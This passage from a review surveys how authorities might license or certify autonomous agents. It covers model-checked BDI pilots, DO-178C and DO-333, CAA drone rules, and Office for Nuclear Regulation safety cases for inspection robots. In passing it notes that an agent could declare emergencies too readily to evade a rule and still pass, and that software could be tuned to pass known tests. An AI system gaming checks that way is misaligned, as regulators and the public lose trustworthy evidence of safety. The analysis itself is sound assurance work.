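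Run-time monitoring and static analysis suit the clearance rule less well than some of the other methods. A run-time monitor can detect that an aircraft is taxiing without permission only after it has started to move. Fisher and colleagues considered monitoring unsuitable for safety properties where even one violation is unacceptable. Static analysis might find that the program reads a variable before giving it a value, but it cannot determine that the programmer meant the aircraft to wait.

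The new part of the framework is the separation between rules and principles, which creates a problem for the proofs. Suppose a fire breaks out beside an aircraft that is waiting for clearance, and nobody answers the radio. The rule requires the aircraft to stay where it is, but good airmanship may require it to move. If it taxis without clearance, the formula "always, if taxiing, then cleared" is false for the complete agent, and AJPF would report a violation.

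The developer could restrict the formula to normal situations. The proof would then depend on how the agent decides that a situation is abnormal, and an agent that declared emergencies too readily could break the rule often and still pass. Among the questions Fisher and colleagues said must be settled for each system are when it may override a rule, how it can recognise such a situation, and how it should then choose what to do. Pilot licensing does little to answer them, because examiners rely on the pilot's judgement to recognise an emergency.

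Their example of an ethical requirement involves a failing aircraft that must either cross a geofence, a boundary it is supposed to stay within, or crash in a populated area. A remote pilot needs to understand that it is right to warn air traffic control and cross the boundary over unpopulated land. If the agent's priorities are explicit in its program, engineers can verify them. Otherwise, they can only put the agent in such scenarios and observe its choices.

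### Licences limited to particular conditions

In *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems*, Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) proposed a different use of licensing, in which an authority would license a system only for specified missions in specified environments. They considered traditional comprehensive testing impractical for autonomous systems, especially those that keep learning. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, on a project for the Air Force Research Laboratory.

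One example in the proposal is an unmanned aircraft that plans its own reconnaissance flights but has trouble in high winds. Wind disturbs its path and its estimates of its speed, which makes a collision more likely near trees and buildings. The authority might first license it for light winds over flat terrain. It could then add licences for stronger winds or for terrain with obstacles, but not both at once, and finally allow general operations.

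Each licence would rest on a set of "dependability cases". A case consists of a claim about the system, evidence for it, and an argument that connects the two. The evidence could include formal proofs and tests that compare the system's behaviour with an independent model of correct behaviour. According to a later summary by the Institute for Defense Analyses, an authority might sometimes license only a particular combination of person and machine.

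Licensing suits model checking because an authority can turn an assumption that engineers cannot yet justify everywhere into a condition of the licence. For example, the Executive's clearance proof assumes that the Planner generates only routes for which the aircraft has permission. Until engineers verify the Planner, an authority could restrict the aircraft to aerodromes with a single taxi route. The Liverpool papers list such assumptions but do not explain how an authority should handle them.

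The Maryland dissertation provides some evidence for starting with limited conditions. It deals with naval aircraft, for which a commanding officer's decision to declare a pilot fully qualified depends largely on trusting the pilot's judgement when something goes wrong. The dissertation breaks down the steps that a qualified pilot takes into basic requirements and specifies an envelope within which a system may act autonomously. It also analyses flight test data from an autonomous system doing a task reserved for pilots. The system completed the task under controlled conditions but failed in conditions that nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would have used judgement. This was only one system and one task, but the failure occurred where the comparison with a pilot is most doubtful.

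### Driving tests for cars

Similar proposals for self-driving cars have focused on testing the whole vehicle from the outside. Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle argued in 2015 that self-driving vehicles should have to pass a licensing test. According to the University of Michigan's *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?*, they observed that most driving tests assess vision, knowledge of the rules and physical control of the vehicle. Manufacturers use different sensors, maps and software, so their cars will drive differently, much as people do.

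According to *Should Autonomous Cars Have to Pass a Driver's Exam?*, Sivak and Schoettle doubted that graduated licensing, which gives new drivers more freedom as they gain experience, would help self-driving cars as it helps people. Practising in good weather may make a teenager better at driving in snow, but it does not do the same for a self-driving car, which improves when its manufacturer upgrades its software (Fortune, 2015), although machine learning could change that.

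This objection does not apply to the stages that Tate and colleagues proposed, because the aircraft does not have to learn anything from flying in light winds. The authority extends the licence when it has better evidence, which may come from a new version of the software or from more testing of the old one.

Mcity, a test centre at the University of Michigan, has put the idea of a driving test into practice. In an article for The Hill, its researchers described a "Driver's Licensing Test" with about 50 tests of basic competence and a "Driving Intelligence Test" that presents the software with especially dangerous situations. Several commercial systems took the first test, which exposed faults that their developers had to correct. Henry Liu, Mcity's director, conceded in Fortune (2024) that no test could prevent every crash. He told Transport Topics that Europe and China already required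 basic third-party tests, while the United States relied on companies to certify themselves.

Mcity's approach does not require access to the program's source code or a program with explicit beliefs and plans, so it would work for a car controlled by a neural network, which AJPF cannot check. But 50 tests and a few hundred scenarios are still a sample, and a manufacturer that knows the tests could tune its software to pass them.

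Other proposals spread the assessment over several stages. Axios' *The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (2019) recommends a series of approval "gates" with simulations, road tests and outside review, like those for commercial drivers, pilots and ships' officers. A developer of autonomous shuttles, writing for the World Economic Forum (2018), prefers a process modelled on the trials of new medicines.

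Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026), in *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, suggested that familiar routines such as driving exams may build more trust than technical checklists. This is plausible, since most people have taken a driving test and few have read a formal proof. But a familiar test could win the public's trust even if it provides weak evidence about a machine.

### What examiners take for granted in a person

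Tests for human pilots can be short because examiners assume a lot. They don't check, for example, whether a pilot would notice that a wing had come off. Fisher and colleagues used this example to show that software needs explicit requirements for things that are obvious to people. They also described a real flight in which an engine exploded and set off many seemingly unrelated alerts. The pilot worked out what had happened and landed safely. An agent with a separate plan for each alert might have responded to each one without recognising their common cause.

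The same problem arises on the taxiway. A pilot with clearance will still stop for a fuel truck, so an examiner has little reason to test for this. An agent that drove into the truck would still satisfy the clearance formula, because the formula does not require it to stop.

Engineers can respond by turning each assumption into a requirement. Fisher and colleagues recommended reviewing the knowledge, senses, experience and values that licensing takes for granted, and the assumptions built into a cockpit designed for human hands and reaction times. This review should find many omissions, but it cannot show that the list is complete, which matters because common sense is useful to a pilot precisely in situations that nobody has listed.

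Some of the differences favour software. Fisher and colleagues noted that an assessor need not worry about an agent's ego or aggression. Pilots have a strong interest in not crashing, which examiners assume without testing. An agent has no such interest, but an assessor can inspect a BDI agent's goals and plans. A checker can test whether the agent ever chooses an action that it believes will cause a crash, which no examiner can do with a person.

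The strongest reply to the comparison's critics is that an exhaustive check covers cases a skill test can miss. An examiner sees one flight and infers that the pilot can handle others. This is usually reasonable, because someone who waits for clearance at one aerodrome will probably do so at the next. But a program may behave perfectly on the test and then fail because a message arrives one step earlier and triggers a different plan. A skill test is therefore weaker evidence about an agent than about a person, which makes an exhaustive check more useful for an agent.

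Model checking covers only the decisions that can arise in the environment model. An examiner sees far fewer decisions, but sees them in the real world, which may include things the modellers did not anticipate, such as a fuel truck. An authority would need both kinds of evidence, even for a task as simple as leaving the ramp.

### Who would hold the licence

A pilot's licence also identifies someone who is accountable. Patchett and colleagues noted that, under international rules, the pilot in command of a remotely piloted aircraft has the same responsibility for safe operation as a pilot on board. If that person is negligent, an authority can suspend the licence and a court can impose a penalty. Suspending an agent's licence would ground the aircraft but would not penalise the agent.

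*Assured Autonomy* (2020) predicts that human operators will still need some form of licence even if engineers can provide strong assurance about the autonomous system. It also leaves open who is responsible for an accident when nobody can tell whether the person, the system or both were at fault. Fisher and colleagues deliberately left the legal responsibilities of designers, owners and operators out of their framework.

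A licence for an agent therefore could not replace the accountability that comes with a pilot's licence. A company or a person would still have to answer for the aircraft that taxied without permission. A pilot's licence can still be used as a source of requirements, because Webster and colleagues wanted evidence for certifying an aircraft, which the manufacturer would provide to the authority.

### When an update changes the licensee

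A pilot who learns a new radio procedure keeps the same licence, because nobody expects this to make the pilot forget about taxi clearance. A small change to an agent's program can have that effect. If a programmer rewrites the plan for reading the controller's messages and accidentally removes a condition from its guard, the updated agent may taxi after any message, and the authority will have assessed only the earlier version.

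Model checking makes an agent easier to reassess than a pilot, because the developer can rerun every check on the new version, whereas an authority could not ask a pilot to repeat every decision of a career after each training course. For the Executive, rerunning the checks might take about two days.

However, the old checks may not be enough. If the update adds a new kind of message, the environment model has to include it, and if the update renames a belief, the formulas have to use the new name. The developer would also need to repeat any simulations and aerodrome demonstrations that the change could affect.

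Tate and colleagues recommended periodic recertification for systems that learn, and thought that testing such systems might never end. A Gwendolen agent with fixed plans is easier to manage, because the authority could limit its approval to one version of the program. That would not be enough if the agent's percepts came from a classifier that keeps learning, because the aircraft's behaviour would change even though the agent's program did not.

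An update can also reach a whole fleet at once, so a missing condition in the taxi plan would affect every aircraft that received it, not just those flown by one pilot with a bad habit. An authority could limit the risk by approving an update for a few aircraft at first and requiring the operator to keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

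## How aviation and nuclear regulators have treated such evidence

Before an authority can approve a model-checked agent, or an update to one, it needs an agreed way to judge the proof. Regulators can support such proofs in ways that are easy to confuse. An authority may accept a proof about a particular agent when approving an aircraft. A standard may allow formal proof as evidence about software in general, without mentioning agents. An authority's staff may also join a research project without committing the authority to accept the results.

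None of the Liverpool and Manchester studies reports that a regulator has accepted a model-checked BDI agent. Manufacturers rarely publish certification files, so there may be an unreported case. The published evidence concerns an aviation standard from 2011 and a nuclear regulator that has worked with the researchers.

### Formal proof in the aviation software standards

DO-178C is the main guidance on software for civil aircraft. RTCA, an American body that develops aviation standards, published it in 2011, and regulators in the United States and Europe accept it as one way to show that software meets their requirements. It defines five levels, from A for software whose failure could be catastrophic to E for software that does not affect safety. Developers have to meet more objectives at higher levels, such as showing that the code satisfies its requirements. For some objectives at those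 levels, someone other than the programmer must check the work.

Patchett and colleagues noted that DO-178C came with companion documents on subjects including formal methods, object-oriented programming and software tools. They considered the formal methods document, DO-333, crucial. It lets a developer use mathematical analysis to meet objectives that would otherwise require reviews or tests.

Under DO-333, a formal method's notation must have a precise mathematical meaning, and the developer must justify every assumption. The method must also be sound, which means it never reports that a property holds when it does not. False alarms are acceptable because they waste time but do not hide faults. Some tests on the aircraft's own computer are still necessary, since analysis of source code can't show that the hardware runs the compiled program correctly.

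So a developer can use a proof about an agent as evidence in the existing system. For the requirement that an aircraft must not taxi without clearance, a developer could submit the formula, AJPF's result and an argument that the environment class covers everything the controller might do, instead of relying only on tests. DO-333 does not settle whether that requirement is enough for software that replaces a pilot. In their 2020 certification framework, Fisher and colleagues found that most existing standards contained little or nothing about autonomy or uncertainty. They also wrote that it was not yet possible to turn written standards into formal specifications that a tool could check.

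### What AJPF and a Gwendolen agent would still need

Suppose a manufacturer wanted to put the 2014 Executive on a real aircraft. A wrong decision could cause a mid-air collision, so its software would belong to level A unless another part of the aircraft offered protection. The Liverpool studies supply only some of the evidence:

| Part | What exists | What the manufacturer would still have to supply |
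|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 23 formulas | a complete list, with each rule traced to its formula and to the plans that satisfy it |
| Agent program | AJPF's results | reviews, tests on the aircraft's computer and a record of which plans the tests used |
| Interpreter | Java classes | level A evidence for all the code that flies |
| Virtual machine and computer | ordinary products | evidence that they run the program correctly and on time |
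| AJPF | the developers' own tests | tool qualification and an argument that the method is sound |
| Environment class | hand-written Java | a justification for each assumption |

The interpreter would probably take the most work. It runs on the aircraft with the agent, so a fault in it could be as dangerous as a fault in a plan. A Java program also keeps taking up memory as it runs, and a routine called a garbage collector later frees what is no longer needed. Engineers would have to show that the aircraft never runs out of memory and that the garbage collector never delays an urgent decision. The companion document on object-oriented programming, DO-332, addresses such problems.

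Developers normally measure test coverage by recording which parts of the code their tests have run. For a Gwendolen agent, the manufacturer would also have to record coverage of the plans. The Java interpreter treats each plan as data, so tests could run every line of the interpreter without once triggering the plan for an intruder.

AJPF may be easier to qualify than its academic origins suggest. DO-330, the document on tools, has five qualification levels, with level 1 the strictest. DO-178C assigns a level according to the harm a faulty tool could do. For level A software, a tool that writes flight code needs level 1, because it could put a fault into the aircraft. A checker can only miss a fault that is already there, so it needs level 5, or level 4 if the developer also relies on its result to skip other work.

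To qualify AJPF, a developer would specify what it should detect and show that it does. The error that the Liverpool group planted in 2011 would make a good test case. The developer would also have to document AJPF's known limits, such as missing a belief that appears and disappears between two inspections. This is a lot of work for a university group, but much less than building flight software to level A.

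A manufacturer might avoid some of the work through the aircraft's design. Patchett and colleagues described how designers reduce the assurance required of one function by adding physically separate functions that can take over or limit the damage. For example, a simple device could hold the brakes until a clearance message arrives. The agent could then no longer cause an unauthorised taxi by itself, and the authority might accept a lower assurance level for that part of its software. The proof would also matter less, because the brake device would provide much of the protection.

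### One failure in a billion flight hours

Certification rules for manned aircraft also require that failures with worse consequences be rarer. Patchett and colleagues gave these limits:

| Consequence | Maximum rate per flight hour | One failure in this much continuous flying |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 6 weeks |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 114,000 years |

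AJPF checks whether a wrong decision is possible in the modelled environment, not how often one would occur. Even if it proves that none is possible, an engineer needs other figures to compare the aircraft with these limits.

Suppose, for illustration, that an unmanned aircraft meets another on a collision course once in every 1,000 flight hours, and that they collide whenever it fails to respond correctly. To stay within the limit for catastrophic failures, it can fail in no more than one encounter in a million. Now suppose that the agent makes a wrong decision in one encounter in 10,000 and the sensor misses one aircraft in 100,000. The collision rate is about

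10⁻³ × (10⁻⁴ + 10⁻⁵) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

Removing every wrong decision cuts the rate by a factor of 11, to 10⁻⁸, which is still ten times the limit. The engineer can only know this from measurements of the sensor and of how often aircraft meet. Random simulation and probabilistic model checking can calculate a failure rate, but they need such measurements too.

Engineers do not normally assign failure rates to software, so the lack of one is less of a handicap in aviation than it might seem. They can measure how quickly a metal part wears out, but a program with a faulty plan fails every time the conditions for that fault arise, and only then. DO-178C therefore requires more rigorous development for software whose failure would be more dangerous, and does not treat level A as a guarantee of one failure in a billion hours. A proof about an agent can contribute to the evidence of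 rigorous development, while the numerical limits apply to sensors, radio links and other hardware.

The limits may not suit an unmanned aircraft. Patchett and colleagues noted in 2015 that nobody had finalised the corresponding rule for such aircraft, although many people expected the same principles to apply. The existing rule is mainly about keeping passengers in the air or landing them safely. But a designer might intend an unmanned aircraft to crash where it will hurt nobody, so an agent that ditches the aircraft in the sea might have made the right decision. The authority would have to classify such outcomes before anyone could write the formula for AJPF to check.

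Patchett and colleagues also doubted that engineers could estimate all the relevant probabilities, because an unmanned aircraft may meet so many situations. Some faults might appear only after years of successful operation. This is a reason to want a proof about the agent's decisions, since such a proof does not depend on how often a modelled situation occurs.

### Rules written around a remote pilot

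Early British guidance could accommodate proofs about an unmanned aircraft's decisions. According to a 2014 summary by Webster and colleagues, the aircraft had to be at least as safe as a manned one, behave equivalently, and be transparent to other airspace users and existing services such as air traffic control. These were guidelines because the regulations had not yet been written.

Model checking is best suited to the requirement for equivalent behaviour. If a pilot must wait for clearance, a proof that the agent also waits is direct evidence of equivalence in that respect. Transparency presumably means that pilots and controllers should not have to treat the aircraft differently, which compliance with the Rules of the Air would also help achieve. Whether the aircraft is "no less safe" depends on accident rates, so a proof about the agent's decisions can only be part of the evidence.

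The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) was more restrictive, insisting that unmanned aircraft have a remote pilot when flying near other civil aircraft. An onboard agent could still take control when the radio link failed. But if the pilot can take over at any time, the manufacturer can base much of the safety argument on the pilot and has less reason to pay for proofs about the agent.

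A remote pilot also creates requirements that the Liverpool group did not check. Their model omits the pilot, and none of the 23 properties concerns an override. A regulator would want to know that the agent gives up control when the pilot takes over and does not resume an old manoeuvre when the pilot returns control. AJPF could check both if the environment class included the pilot's commands.

By 2023, British regulators oversaw a large drone industry that mostly flew small aircraft by remote control. In an industry update, the CAA (2023) counted 513,860 registered drone flyers and operators. It sorted operations into three categories: open, for low-risk flights; specific, for which the operator must obtain an authorisation; and certified, which is the closest to manned aviation.

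About 3,600 operators held authorisations in the specific category, and around 3,500 of them used the same predefined risk assessment. Operators who use a predefined assessment accept a standard set of conditions instead of making a new safety argument, so very few operators had reason to offer a proof about decision-making software.

The CAA was already authorising some flights beyond the remote pilot's visual line of sight and wanted to make them routine. Its programme covered risk assessment, remote pilot competence, organisations to assess whether drones are fit to fly, and airspace. A proof about an agent could support a risk assessment or an assessment of the aircraft, but the CAA's update does not mention formal verification.

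The rules for the certified category, which best fits an aircraft like the Executive's, did not yet exist. The CAA had agreed in March 2023 to develop regulations for certifying the aircraft and their operations and for licensing remote pilots, so it still planned to license a person rather than an agent. It also planned to publish an AI strategy in summer 2024 that would consider, among other questions, how to regulate AI in aerospace while keeping it safe and secure. The update covers only the CAA's plans as of September 2023, not its later decisions.

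### Principles written with a nuclear regulator

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has worked more closely with the researchers. It checks the safety of systems on civil nuclear sites, where robots can enter areas too radioactive for people. ONR sent representatives to two workshops with academics, robot developers and nuclear operators. According to *Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2020), the discussions revealed no standard good practice for building autonomous robots so that they can be robustly verified. The researchers and ONR then began to write guidelines.

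The result was a white paper by Luckcuck, Fisher, Dennis and colleagues (2021), *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems*. Three of its six authors worked for ONR. They recommended designing any component that makes high-risk decisions so that engineers can verify its choices thoroughly, for example with formal methods. They compared choosing an AI technique to choosing a programming language for a safety-critical system, where ease of verification should be a major factor. They thought an agent-based system was likely to be easier to verify formally than one based on machine learning.

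This is close to the Liverpool argument for BDI agents, which is unsurprising because Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis wrote part of both. The regulator's staff may have influenced the recommendations on everything around the agent:

- Keep the physical barriers that already contain the robot, at least at first.
- Keep remote control available as a backup.
- Use opaque machine learning only where it is necessary, and have a component that is easier to analyse check its output.
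- Combine formal methods with simulation and physical tests.
- Monitor the robot in operation, in case the assumptions made during design turn out to be false.

The white paper also recommends that developers consider what would happen if a verification tool missed an error and, if the consequences were serious, use an independent method to look for errors of that kind. For higher levels of assurance, it suggests comparing the results of more than one tool that a third party has accredited. Such a comparison would be difficult with AJPF, because a second accredited checker for Gwendolen would have to exist first. Exporting AJPF's graph to Spin would not provide full independence, since AJPF would still have built the graph.

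Formal methods are only one part of the recommended evidence, and the white paper acknowledges that they are not always practicable. It also cites a study of a robot's navigation software in which a fairly crude simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs found in field tests. The study could count only bugs that the field tests had revealed, so it does not show how many more a model checker would find, which a regulator could reasonably ask.

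Three of the white paper's authors were from ONR, but the paper did not become regulatory policy. *Developing Guidelines for Autonomous Systems in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, 2022) describes it as a basis for further consultation and discussion.

In their design for a robot that inspects nuclear waste drums, Luckcuck and colleagues also proposed letting an inspector ask the robot why it can't go to a point too close to a drum. The agent would try the instruction without carrying it out and report which safety rule prevented it. A regulator might find this useful because inspectors could test the agent with their own examples instead of relying entirely on formulas. But Luckcuck and colleagues expected to have to modify the agent's reasoning cycle, so the developer would have to run AJPF on the modified version.

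### A robot in a nuclear storage pond

The most detailed account of how a regulator might treat a model-checked agent is *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023). It outlines a safety case for a hypothetical robot that surveys a pond of spent nuclear fuel. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and Sellafield Ltd, which runs a large nuclear site, contributed to the work and commented on it.

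The safety case concentrates on the danger that the robot will hit the pond's structure or contents. Anderson and Dennis compared two ways to prevent this. In the simpler one, whiskers around the robot press switches when they touch something, and the switches cut power to the propellers. The other uses a rule-based agent of the kind that AJPF can check:

1. An image classifier and a separate sensor, such as ultrasound, look for obstacles.
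2. If either reports an obstacle, the agent receives a warning.
3. The agent chooses how to avoid the obstacle, for instance by steering away or reversing.
4. Conventional control software carries out the manoeuvre.
5. If the agent takes too long, a timer can trigger a complete stop.

The classifier can make the robot safer, but the safety case does not count this benefit, because Anderson and Dennis did not think anyone could yet justify a claim about the classifier's reliability. For example, if the ultrasonic sensor misses 1% of obstacles and the classifier would catch half of those, the robot misses only 0.5%, but the safety case must still use the 1% figure.

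British nuclear practice requires two kinds of claim about the agent. The first is a deterministic claim that the developers have followed the right standards and good practice, which AJPF's proof could support. The second is a probability of failure, which a yes-or-no proof does not supply. The lack of a probability is therefore a bigger problem here than under DO-178C. For the whiskers, engineers can estimate the probability from the failure rates of a few switches and relays.

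The regulator also expects the developers to show that they built and verified the system well, and independent assessors to check the final software on the hardware that will run it. The developers could use AJPF and the assessors could rerun it, but the assessors would still have to test the software on the robot's computer.

Anderson and Dennis were reasonably certain that the whiskers could be used straight away. They thought the agent might be feasible in the medium term, if someone developed the necessary tools. AJPF's framework was academic software that depended on Java, and they would have preferred a language and operating system designed for safety-critical work. They also knew of no program model checker that could handle time limits, which is why their design needs a timer. Dennis is one of AJPF's main developers and had no obvious reason to exaggerate its shortcomings, so their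 assessment is strong evidence that the tools were not ready in 2023.

Better tools would not necessarily persuade a regulator to accept verification of the agent as safety evidence. The law requires operators to keep risks as low as is reasonably practicable, and Anderson and Dennis wrote that the simplest effective protection is always preferable. If whisker sensors prevent dangerous collisions, a regulator has little reason to consider a proof about an agent's beliefs.

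The agent might still be useful alongside the whiskers. If the whiskers stopped the robot too often, their parts would wear out and an annoyed operator might switch them off. An agent that avoids most obstacles would reduce the number of stops, and the safety case would need only a modest claim about the agent.

Researchers are still working on giving the agent the safety role. In *Safe-ROS* (2025), a BDI agent serves as a robot's safety function, the part meant to prevent accidents whatever the rest of the software does. The developers checked the agent with AJPF. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (2025) thanks regulatory and assurance bodies for taking part in a workshop, which shows that regulators are still interested in the field. Neither paper is evidence that a regulator has approved such a robot.

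### ONR turns to machine learning

ONR's general policy does not rule out a model-checked agent. In April 2024, ONR responded to a government request to regulators with a paper on its approach to AI (ONR, 2024). ONR described its framework as "technology neutral" and said that AI is subject to the same principles as any other technology. The framework sets goals and leaves operators to show how they meet them. An operator could therefore offer a proof from AJPF, but no rule gives such a proof automatic credit, so the operator would have to persuade ONR that it supports a safety claim.

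Most of ONR's detailed work on AI has been about machine learning. A research report ONR published in 2021 calls opacity a significant challenge, because people often can't follow how a learned system reaches a decision. An explicit agent program largely avoids this problem, but the agent's beliefs may still come from a learned classifier.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes two trials in which the regulator discussed proposed uses of AI with industry before any formal application. Both concerned systems trained on labelled examples to interpret images (supervised machine learning). The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation. The project aimed to move gradually from uses with little autonomy or effect on safety to more ambitious ones. ONR stated that the report was not a formal regulatory position. The trials did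 not test a BDI agent's decisions.

A month earlier, the consultancy Adelard had completed a plan for ONR's future work, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026). It describes standards for AI and machine learning as too immature to be a solid basis for assessment. It recommends developing assessment methods for systems with up to "limited control" before attempting fully autonomous ones. It also mentions a division into reactive, rule-based and principle-based systems, similar to the three layers Fisher and colleagues proposed, but does not base its risk ratings on this division.

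If a failure could significantly affect safety, Adelard rates the risk as medium when monitors or operators can easily detect the failure, and high when the output is plausible but wrong. If the waste-store robot drives towards a drum that it believes is too close, a simple monitor can compare its belief with its action and stop it. The AJPF model checker can rule out such a decision before the robot is built. But if the robot wrongly believes that the drum is far away, its behaviour looks sensible and passes both checks. AJPF therefore helps most with the medium-risk failures, and the high-risk ones require better evidence about the sensors.

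### Explaining the limited uptake

Immature tools are the best-supported explanation for the lack of reported approvals, because Anderson and Dennis give that explanation and it matches the work that DO-178C would require. The explanation is incomplete, since companies pay to improve immature tools when they expect a return. A manufacturer would have to fund a flight-worthy interpreter and the qualification of AJPF without knowing whether a regulator would accept the result. Designers of unmanned aircraft faced the same impasse before there were rules for those aircraft.

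A shortage of products makes this worse. AOS has sold BDI software, but the Liverpool proofs apply to Gwendolen, a language that came out of university research. Regulators assess a particular aircraft or robot rather than a programming language, so somebody has to apply for approval of one. There may be good reasons not to build it with a BDI agent. Luckcuck acknowledged that writing an agent's knowledge by hand takes extra work and that some problems are hard to express as rules.

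ICAO's rules were built around remote pilots, which probably reduced demand for such evidence in aviation, since a company could fly its drones without proving anything about an autonomous pilot. But the rules can't fully explain why the technology remained at the research stage, because the same happened with robots in nuclear storage ponds, where ICAO's rules don't apply.

The attention given to machine learning is a weaker explanation. It may well have drawn money and regulators' time away from agents in recent years, and both uses that ONR described in 2026 were for learned systems. But the main aircraft studies appeared between 2011 and 2014, when machine learning was much less prominent in regulation, and they report no regulatory approval either. Machine learning could also create a use for model-checked agents, because the 2021 white paper recommends using a more analysable component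 to check its output.

Competition from simpler safety devices may matter more than any of these factors except the state of the tools. A regulator can quickly understand a whisker switch or a brake interlock and estimate how often it will fail. An agent is worth the extra evidence it requires only where stopping is not safe enough, as with an aircraft that has lost its radio link in flight.
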